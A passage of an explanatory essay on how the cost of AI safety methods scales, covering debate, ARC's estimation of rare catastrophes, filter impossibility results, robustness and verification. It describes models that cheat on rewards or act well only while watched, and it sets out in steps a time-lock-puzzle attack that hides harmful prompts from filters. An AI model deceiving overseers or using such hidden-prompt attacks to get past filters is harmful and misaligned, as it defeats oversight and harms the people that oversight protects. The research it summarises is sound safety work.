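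The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, but the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, which closed 45 per cent of the gap to training with the correct answers. The added overhead was in training, where the model learned more slowly because only half of each batch taught it to solve problems and the researchers had cut the learning rate fourfold. They measured accuracy on the solver's answers alone, so the finished model can run without the critic or the judge.

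The result is encouraging for overseers that know less than the system they train, but the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which persuaded the judge. A still weaker judge was easier to fool. An extra round of debate compensated for this, but again increased the compute needed for each judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements in four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

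Some developers already use expensive checks during large training runs. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an AI grader removes the reward from any attempt it confirms as cheating. The share of attempts confirmed as cheating stayed below 2 per cent throughout, but this excludes any cheating the grader missed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production, so the evidence for them still comes from research experiments.

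### What the trained system inherits

Distillation trains an efficient system to reproduce the behaviour of one that needs more compute. It copies what the overseer approves of, but some safety methods depend on how a system works. The cautious learner is safe because it compares many models before every action. An ordinary network trained on its actions could learn to ask for help in familiar situations, but it would not compare models, so the theorem would not apply to it. Similarly, people can trace how a sparse model reaches an answer, but they can't do this for an ordinary network trained to give the same answers.

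A network with goals of its own could also give every answer the overseer wants for as long as it expects to be judged. The overseer might detect this by examining the network's internal calculations as well as its answers. Christiano allowed for such inspection but wasn't sure it would help, because that depends on how transparent the network is.

Good behaviour can carry over to new cases of the same kind. With Li and colleagues' targeted audits, the rate of cheating on programming problems that the models had not trained on fell from about 15 per cent at the start to between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. But the researchers trained the models for only 40 steps after cheating emerged, and didn't test whether it would return with longer training or in larger models.

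## Can theory replace a growing overhead with a bounded one?

If an overseer has to spend longer on each judgement as AI systems improve, oversight becomes a growing overhead. Some researchers try to prove limits on this kind of overhead. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge with far less computing power, and theorems limit how much work the judge and the honest debater have to do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on a different overhead, that of finding out how often a model would do something catastrophic. It hopes to do this by analysing the model's weights, with no more computation than it would take to run the model on many random inputs.

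### Debate between unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to win arguments against each other in a zero-sum game. Two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave more true and useful information. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

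The full case for an answer may be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single path through it. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2^100. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent picks it. After 100 such halvings only one number is left, and the judge, who could never go through all of the roughly 10^30 numbers, only has to check whether that one is prime.

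Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect play and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. An amount of time or memory is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the length of the question. Debate also adds no run-time overhead, because the trained system can answer without debating.

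However, the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. To win the argument about primes, an honest debater has to know the correct counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, or about 10^15 steps for 100 bits and 10^30 for 200. A dishonest debater may need much less computation, since it can make up its counts. If honest debaters can't do the computation they need to win, training will reward dishonest ones. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE.

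### Limiting the honest debater's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Each debate is about a procedure of T steps that people would accept, where some steps require human judgement. One debater carries out the procedure and writes down every step. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge and the debaters may also question separate copies of each debater, which can't coordinate their answers.

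If l is the length of a question put to a person, and people always answer the same question in the same way, the bounds are:

- The honest debater's work is O(T log T).
- The judge's work is O(l log T).
- The number of questions that people have to answer is O(1), however long the procedure is.

The table gives the honest debater's work as a multiple of T for three possible bounds, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms in base 2.

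| Steps in the task (T) | Work of 2^T | Work of T² | Work of T log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^13 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10^28 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10^298 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | a number with over 300,000 digits | 1,000,000 | 20 |

If a method's work grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task, T, even a task of 100 steps is infeasible, while polynomial work may be feasible. But with polynomial work, the overhead can still grow with the task. If the method does T² work, the ratio of its work to T doubles whenever the task gets twice as long. If it does T log T work, the ratio still grows without limit, though only from 20 to 40 between a million steps and a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state a bound of O(T), which would be a constant factor, for the case where the honest debaters receive a proposed solution along with the problem.

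All these ratios compare the debate with the T-step procedure, not with the unaligned benchmark. T is the length of an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. An unaligned system might reach an equally good answer in far fewer steps, through calculations that nobody can follow. The overhead is a constant factor if the checkable argument always takes 100 times as much work as those calculations, but it grows if the argument takes the square of their work. The theorem doesn't establish which is the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that very capable systems may do polynomial-time computations for which no checkable argument of polynomial length exists.

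This version of debate has a run-time overhead too. When the finished system is in use, the debate continues without human judges, and users trust an answer only if the second debater finds no flaw in it. If the second debater does as much work as the first, the run-time ratio is about 2.

### How many questions is a constant number?

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to decide whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. The debater predicts that 75 per cent of people would see a flaw. If its opponent disputes this, the judge asks many people and compares the results with the prediction.

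Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K·δ. The method then needs O(K²) human answers. If K stays constant as tasks get longer, so does this number. But the method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and for some procedures K grows in proportion to T.

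With K fixed, the number of answers the judge needs is O(1), but it can still be large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192·d²·log 100 answers about the disputed step, where d is 150·K. If K is 1 and the logarithm is natural, that is about 20 million answers, which the judge uses to detect errors as small as one part in 600. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical protocol could surely manage with fewer answers.

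Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's effort more finely, by counting the bits of the debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can answer a yes-or-no question, log2(s) + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the number of a gate it says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads 53 bits for a circuit with 10^15 gates and 63 for one with 10^18.

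The judge's reading overhead is therefore sublinear, growing by only ten bits when the computation becomes a thousand times larger. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it bounds the human time needed but not the compute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. For a large piece of software, it would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate like the one about primes, the debaters avoid this by dividing a claim into smaller claims and expanding only the part in dispute, but a dishonest debater can exploit this method.

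Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which, because that would require factoring x, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that. If the honest opponent picks a range at random, it will probably pick one without a factor.

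Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early debate experiments. An honest debater may need exponential work to refute an argument that took little work to produce. With ten subclaims in each round and ten rounds, guessing at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 10 billion debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into q subclaims, and an estimator assigns probabilities to their answers. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. Each round checks the new probabilities against the previous ones, and the last round, after d levels of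 subclaims, checks them against human judgement.

In a simple case where exactly one of ten claims is false, the estimator can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. These probabilities imply that the whole argument fails. The prover could gain an advantage only by identifying the false claim, which it is unable to do.

The theorem covers honest and dishonest provers separately. An honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Against any fixed prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to the share of questions the prover answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. The size of this estimator is at most

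O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where n is the length of the question, and the estimator may consult a copy of the prover at every step. The honest side's work is therefore a limited multiple of the dishonest side's, even when finding the flaw would take exponential work.

### What the guarantee assumes

The honest prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim it uses. The argument must also be stable, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 subclaims that must all hold has a ρ of 100.

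When arguments are unstable, the estimator can still defeat false ones, but an honest prover may also lose with a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it also means the developer loses capability. If no stable argument exists for some class of questions, extra compute won't recover that capability. The researchers suggest handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

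Stability turned out to be hard to define. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one. Its algorithm for building the estimator needs the true answers at each step, and computing them would take exponential work. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an empirical question.

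We can use the bound to estimate how the overhead would grow. The full argument has about q^d parts at the lowest level. We can tell honest provers from dishonest ones only if η is smaller than about 1/ρ^(d+1), so the work a debate requires grows with ρ^(2d). Suppose q = 8 and ρ = 2, which is the value of ρ for a simple majority among eight subclaims that are all true. The full argument then grows as 8^d and the debate as 4^d, which is the full argument's size to the power of two thirds. As d grows, the debate therefore takes much less work than checking the full argument.

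But the factor q·2^(3q) is already about 134 million when q is 8. Even if we ignore n and the constants hidden by the O, the bound on the debate's compute falls below the size of the full argument only after 46 rounds, when the argument has about 3 × 10^41 parts. By this measure, the method is a galactic algorithm. The compute it actually needs may be far below the bound, as it was for the cautious learner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large the estimator has to be.

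Other theorists are trying to remove the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover convinces the judge, for computations that can also call on an outside source such as human judgement.

### Why sampling is the yardstick

Debate helps a judge decide whether one answer is right. ARC wants to know how a model behaves across all the inputs it might receive, including ones nobody has tried. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs. Estimating an average to within e takes about 1/e² runs, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Seeing an event of probability q even once takes about 1/q runs.

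This takes a lot of compute when catastrophes are rare. A thousand-token answer from the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. To see one failure that occurs once in a billion answers, testers need about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 per cent of a training run of 10^26. For a failure that occurs once in a trillion answers, they need 20 times the whole training run. A developer who wanted to train the model to avoid such failures would have to keep making new estimates as the model changed.

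ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's structure could reduce this overhead. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get a catastrophe probability of 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

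### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For any neural network architecture, it holds that there is an estimator that takes in a network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation may be about as long as the weights themselves, and people don't have to understand it. For any level of precision ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

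1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is, on average, no larger than the error from sampling with that many runs.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it works out the answer from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Nobody has defined the third condition formally, but an example shows how a mechanistic estimator differs from sampling. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 of the inputs we try, out of 2^n possible inputs, and we have no other evidence that its average is above 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2^n, because it counts only what it has checked. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to reach the right answer. This caution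 matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that testers try.

An explanation could defeat the purpose by containing the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, and asking for estimates that are accurate on average over random contexts. The explanation is too short to list an answer for each context.

The principle is bold because it would imply that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and their strategies, without having them play. ARC's intuition is that if a network's average output differs from a simple calculation's prediction by too much to be chance, something in the network's structure must explain the difference. Given that explanation, choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random.

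An estimator that only matches sampling would not solve the problem of rare catastrophes. For an event of probability q, the outputs have a variance of about q, so the second condition allows a squared error of ε²·q. An estimate that is accurate to within q needs ε² to be at most q, and the first condition then allows the computation of about 1/q runs, which is also what sampling needs. The estimator's overhead would therefore keep growing if the tolerated failure rate had to keep falling. ARC is counting on doing much better for trained networks, because they have so much structure.

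### Results for random networks

ARC has proved a version of the principle for multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies perceptrons with random weights and estimates their average output over random inputs.

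Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and correlations of the values in the first layer. It then uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and so on, without ever running an input through the network. For more precision, it also tracks higher-order statistics that describe how three or more values vary together.

For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their basic method takes at most a constant multiple of that time, and that a more compact version takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The compact version's advantage over sampling therefore grows with the width of the network. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers with polynomial functions between them, and the guarantee holds on average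 over random weights.

In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, the compact methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so deeper networks would also have to be wider. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

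The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling would need roughly 6 million runs for the same accuracy, about 1,000 times as many. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were almost as low as one in 57 million.

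These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, a small share of the operations took up most of the running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix this.

ARC has found similar methods for a few other problems with random inputs. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random logic formulas, for example. ARC has also set up a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the estimators for random perceptrons.

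### From random networks to trained ones

Real models don't have random weights, and training gives them the structure that matters. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than SGD. They think this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights.

The basic principle is only that an explanation exists, but for trained networks somebody also has to find it. ARC's second version therefore has an explaining algorithm that follows the training process and records structure as it forms. ARC conjectures that this takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it takes as long as training, the overhead is 100 per cent, a ratio of 2, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. This would be a constant-factor training overhead,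 not counting the compute for the estimates themselves, and the finished model would need no more compute to run.

An estimator may need to follow training because a finished network's structure could be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, an estimator given only the weights could not recover their structure, much as an honest debater cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

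If the estimator also had to verify the explanation, ARC would allow it extra time in proportion to the number of weights. That is a factor of 10^12 for a trillion-parameter model, and it grows with model size. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to use that much compute, and argues that an explanation recorded during training can be trusted without verification.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained. Its 2026 overview still lists large gaps. ARC has no complete account of what kinds of structure a network can contain, and has not fully understood a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. It has also spent little time on real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which don't follow a known mathematical distribution.

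## Are there proofs that safety must cost more as systems grow?

A lower bound is a proof that any method of providing a guarantee needs at least a certain amount of resources. Researchers have proved lower bounds for several guarantees that matter for safety, and some of the required amounts grow very fast. But none of the proofs compares a safe system with an equally capable unaligned one, so none establishes that the overhead ratio must grow. They do help identify which guarantees could come to need a lot of resources, and why.

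### Reaching agreement on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of N agents, made up of people and AI systems, has M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of the D states a task could be in. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true, and tell each other what score they expect. They have reached agreement when any two agents' expected scores on any objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

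Nayebi deliberately makes the agents' job easy. They are rational and cooperative, have unlimited computing power, and receive every message without errors. If agreement is expensive even then, he argues, people should expect it to be at least as hard in practice. His main lower bounds use the symbol Ω, the counterpart of big-O, which means "at least some fixed multiple of":

- On some problems, any way of communicating takes Ω(M·N²·log(1/ε)) bits.
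- If each bit can shift the evidence only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a shared prior by a standard method, they need Ω(M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε))) bits in the worst case. Here ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are.
- If the agents have limited computing power and estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, they may need on the order of e^D samples.

D can be enormous. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are about a billion states, and every further fact doubles the number.

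*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proved the general bound with a simple example. Each agent privately holds a random whole number from a range of size 2^n, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers, divided by 2^(n+1). If one agent sends another only t bits about its number, the two agree with probability at most 2ε·2^t. To agree with probability 1 − δ, they need at least log2((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, or about 5.6 when ε and δ are both 0.01. Multiplying this by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, and by the number of objectives gives the bound.

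The last step counts each pair separately, but one message can serve many pairs. In this example, the agents could send their numbers, suitably rounded, to a coordinator who adds them up and sends everyone the total. That takes about 2N·log2(N/ε) bits for each objective. With 1,000 agents and an ε of 0.01, the total is about 34,000 bits, while counting pairs gives a supposed minimum of 2.8 million. The example therefore supports a number of bits that grows roughly in proportion to N, not N². Some other objective may need N² growth, but this argument doesn't prove it.

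Even if we accept the general bound as stated, it is modest for realistic numbers. With 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and an ε of 0.01, M·N²·log2(1/ε) is about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. The bound becomes prohibitively large if M is as large as D, so that every state has its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

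The bounds that involve D are more worrying, but they depend on how much the agents' beliefs differ. Nayebi suggests that ν may be small for models trained largely on human data. If ν shrank in proportion to 1/D, the term D·ν would not grow. The e^D bound comes from a case in which two agents disagree only about an extremely rare state. They need about 1/ν samples to discover the disagreement, and Nayebi sets ν to about e^−D. With only 100 states, ν is about 4 × 10^-44. Sampling usually has this difficulty with rare events, and ARC hopes to avoid it by analysing a network's structure.

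Nayebi concludes more broadly from these results that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. An AI system hacks its reward when it finds states that score well but that people wouldn't want. People who have a limited number of samples will leave some bad states unchecked. But whether a system finds those states, and how much harm they do, depends on more than their number.

For two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates that agreement could take about 10^(19 trillion) calls to basic subroutines. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, not a lower bound for all algorithms, so a better algorithm might need far fewer calls. The figure also depends heavily on the details of the analysis, since a similar example in the paper's 2025 version gave about 10^(26 billion).

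Some of this overhead also applies to the unaligned benchmark. Helpfulness is one of Nayebi's examples of an objective, and a developer with no regard for safety still has to find out what customers want. If the benchmark's developer pursues one objective and a careful developer pursues five, the general bound is five times as high for the careful developer at any N and ε, which is a constant factor. The factor would grow only if the number of safety objectives grew faster than the number of ordinary ones.

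Nayebi's ways around the barriers follow from the formulas. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi recommended choosing a small set of values for each setting, such as a coding assistant, or relying on a few values that most people share. One of these shared values is corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction and doesn't try to stop people from shutting it down. When D is large, he would concentrate testing on the states that matter most for safety. This could keep the overhead steady as D grows, provided people can recognise those states and their number stays small.

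### Filters that are cheaper than the model

A filter outside the model is an obvious way to keep overhead low. Developers can train the model exactly as they would train the unaligned benchmark, then add a smaller program that blocks harmful requests or answers. If the filter's compute grows more slowly than the model's, the overhead is sublinear and meets even Christiano's standard that overhead be a shrinking share of total compute.

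Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this can't work for every model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of hiding a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have studied such puzzles since the 1990s. An attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker multiplies two large primes to get n, and picks a random number r.
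2. The key is the number that results from squaring r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The attacker knows the primes, which allow a shortcut. Anyone else must, as far as cryptographers know, do all t squarings one after another.
3. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the key and combines the result with the puzzle to make a string that looks random.
4. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose each word of an innocent prompt. The attacker uses this string instead, and gets a prompt that looks just as innocent.
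5. The model works out the string from the prompt, does the t squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that can't run long enough to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one, unless the puzzle is easier than cryptographers believe. Blocking the attack would mean blocking harmless prompts too. The modified model behaves as before on nearly all ordinary prompts, so testing it on them is unlikely to reveal the problem.

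If the original model takes about t steps per token, then by the theorem there is some constant c below 1 such that every filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^c fails. Suppose c is 0.8. A filter whose running time grows as t^0.5 then fails, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. When the model's work per token grows 10,000-fold, this filter's work grows only 100-fold, so its share of the total shrinks. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always does one hundredth as much work as the model, because t/100 is greater than t^c for large enough t, whatever c is. The theorem therefore rules out many sublinear overheads for this kind of filter, but not a constant ratio of 1.01.

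Ball and colleagues argue that a filter should use less compute than the model anyway. If it used as much, developers could train a trustworthy model instead, and a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning. They apply this argument to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but has no goals of its own, as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio's group acknowledges that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If the two also use similar amounts of compute, running both takes about twice as much as running the agent alone. Ball and colleagues doubt that anyone would then need the untrusted agent, but a developer might still want it for actions that the Scientist AI was not built to take.

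Two further theorems are much stronger. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter that runs in polynomial time can detect the harmful prompts. Even a filter that used 1,000 times as much compute as the model would fail. These theorems require a model that cooperates with attackers, but they need weaker cryptographic assumptions than the time-lock puzzle does.

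Filtering answers instead of prompts doesn't solve the problem. Ball and colleagues show that for any model whose answers are varied enough, there is another model of similar speed whose harmful answers filters can't distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filters run for longer than the model. The proof hides puzzles in the answers and defines an answer as harmful if its puzzle contains a harmful message, so whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle the filter can't solve. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would make harm easier to determine, but would only defeat filters that run for less time. A real answer could fit this pattern if, for example, it were a complicated plan whose effects nobody could know without carrying it out.

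A filter that rewrites prompts could destroy the hidden string. Ball and colleagues connect such filters to watermarking, which hides a mark in generated text to show where it came from. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to get harmful requests past a filter that makes only those edits.

All these results concern what a filter can detect from outside the model. They don't cover training that prevents a model from behaving this way, or a monitor that reads the model's internal calculations and might detect the decrypted request. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited contrived-looking flaws before. In 2016, for example, someone stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Still, nobody has shown that ordinary training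 produces models that solve hidden puzzles. The theorem is best read as a limit on what a filter that uses little compute can guarantee about an unknown model, and it doesn't estimate how often filters fail.

### Resisting small changes to the input

Robustness in image classifiers is an older example of a safety property with a proven overhead. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. A robust classifier still gives the right answer after any change up to some fixed size.

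Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that robustness can require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. Their simplest setting uses a hidden list of d numbers, each about 1 in size. Every example is either this list or its negative, plus random noise of about d^(1/4) on each number, and the learner has to tell the two kinds apart. One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because weak evidence from all d numbers adds up.

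Now suppose an adversary can shift every number slightly. After one example, the learner's estimate of each hidden number is off by about d^(1/4), and the adversary can exploit all these errors at once. Averaging n examples divides the errors by √n, so n must grow roughly as √d to keep the errors no larger than the hidden numbers. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, since the number of examples must grow at least as fast as √d / log d. For a colour image 32 pixels square, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. At 224 pixels square, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

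*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) later changed the practical meaning of this result by showing that, with enough unlabelled images, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. The paper splits a robust classifier's error into its ordinary error and how often small changes to an image alter its answer. Measuring the second part doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it can be done with unlabelled images. The learner still needs more data, but unlabelled data is usually much cheaper than labelled data.

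More data can also widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved this for two simple data models and worked out whether and when the gap begins to shrink. A developer who measured the gap only while it was widening might conclude that the overhead grows forever.

Robustness may also require larger models. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) considers models that fit n noisy data points, where each input has d dimensions. About n parameters are enough to fit the points, but a model needs about nd to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input have only small effects on the output. The output of a model with p parameters must somewhere change at a rate of at least about √(nd/p). For colour images 32 pixels square (d = 3,072), this rate is at least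 about 55 when p = n, ignoring constants.

The proof assumes that the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which implies that a smooth function of many variables takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Any one smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match n noisy labels, with a probability that falls exponentially as n·d grows. So a family of models must be exponentially large to contain a match, and a family that large requires about n·d parameters.

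The factor d depends on the kind of data, not the amount. If the images stay the same size, d is constant, though large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without the isoperimetry condition the bound weakens to √(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough, without the extra factor of d.

The unaligned benchmark may also have some of these extra parameters. Bubeck and Sellke offer their theorem as a partial explanation of why successful networks already have far more parameters than they need to fit their data. If developers use such large networks for reasons other than safety, smoothness adds less to the ratio than the factor of d suggests. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the trillion-parameter language model in the earlier example, because that model has fewer parameters than its 15 trillion training tokens and can't fit them all exactly.

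### Checking a network exactly

Developers could try to prove that a network never misbehaves within some range of inputs, instead of training it to be robust and testing it. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that this verification problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties, in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose answers are quick to check. If no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, as most computer scientists believe, exact verification has a growing overhead.

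*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes the difficulty to the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. If we know which ReLUs are active (passing on their input), the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues nevertheless checked properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their algorithm, Reluplex, first solves the linear equations while ignoring the ReLU rules. It then repairs the units that break the rules, and uses the equations to find many units that must always be active or always inactive. It tries both possibilities for a unit only when it can't make progress otherwise. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026),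 which describes a version for image-processing networks, reports that in many cases the algorithm never has to do this.

Typical running time is therefore far below 2^n but can still be long. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a 300-unit network. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that the method cannot scale to large networks. Newer methods rule out many combinations at once with approximate bounds that are quick to calculate.

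Approximate methods can also be used on their own. They never certify an unsafe network, but they may fail to certify a safe one. Researchers have also trained networks to be easier to verify, with some loss of performance. Both approaches reduce the compute needed for verification, but developers may have to discard good networks or accept less capable ones, so part of the overhead becomes lost capability instead of extra compute.

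### What the bounds mean for the overhead ratio

The table shows what drives the cost in each case, and whether the overhead ratio must rise if developers only make the model larger.

| Guarantee | What drives the cost | Proven or expected growth | Must the ratio rise with model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on every objective | Objectives M and agents N | M·N²·log(1/ε), though the example supports only about N | No, unless safety objectives multiply faster than ordinary ones |
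| A filter that stops hidden harmful prompts | The model's work per token, t | At least about t^c, for some c below 1 | No, a constant ratio remains possible |
| Robust learning in the simple setting | Size of each input, d | √d / log d times as many examples | No, if inputs stay the same size |
| A smooth fit to noisy data | Size of each input, d | d times as many parameters | No, if inputs stay the same size |
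| Exact verification | Number of ReLUs | Faster than any polynomial, if most computer scientists are right | Yes in the worst case, under the same assumption |

Exact verification has the clearest link to model size, but it is also the most demanding guarantee in the table. A proof that it requires a lot of computation does not show that weaker guarantees do too. For example, testing to a fixed failure rate takes no more trials for a large network than for a small one. Such testing may be enough for a spelling checker, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

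Even when a guarantee is impossible in general, a limited version may be practical. In his talk, Nayebi reported that no external filter can be foolproof for every possible agent, because the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in all cases, however long it runs. But if auditors repeatedly check an agent's behaviour over a limited period, they can solve this limited version of the problem in polynomial time.

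Worst-case bounds can also be far above typical overhead, so they are unreliable for forecasting a developer's overhead. Reluplex skips nearly all of its 2^300 combinations, and the cautious learner needed far fewer questions than its bound allowed.

But worst cases become more likely when somebody is looking for them. Attackers look for prompts that get past the filter, and training that rewards a model for satisfying a filter can lead it to exploit whatever the filter misses. The time-lock puzzles are also hard almost every time. Only the model in that proof is unusual, so the danger depends on how likely developers are to train or receive one like it.

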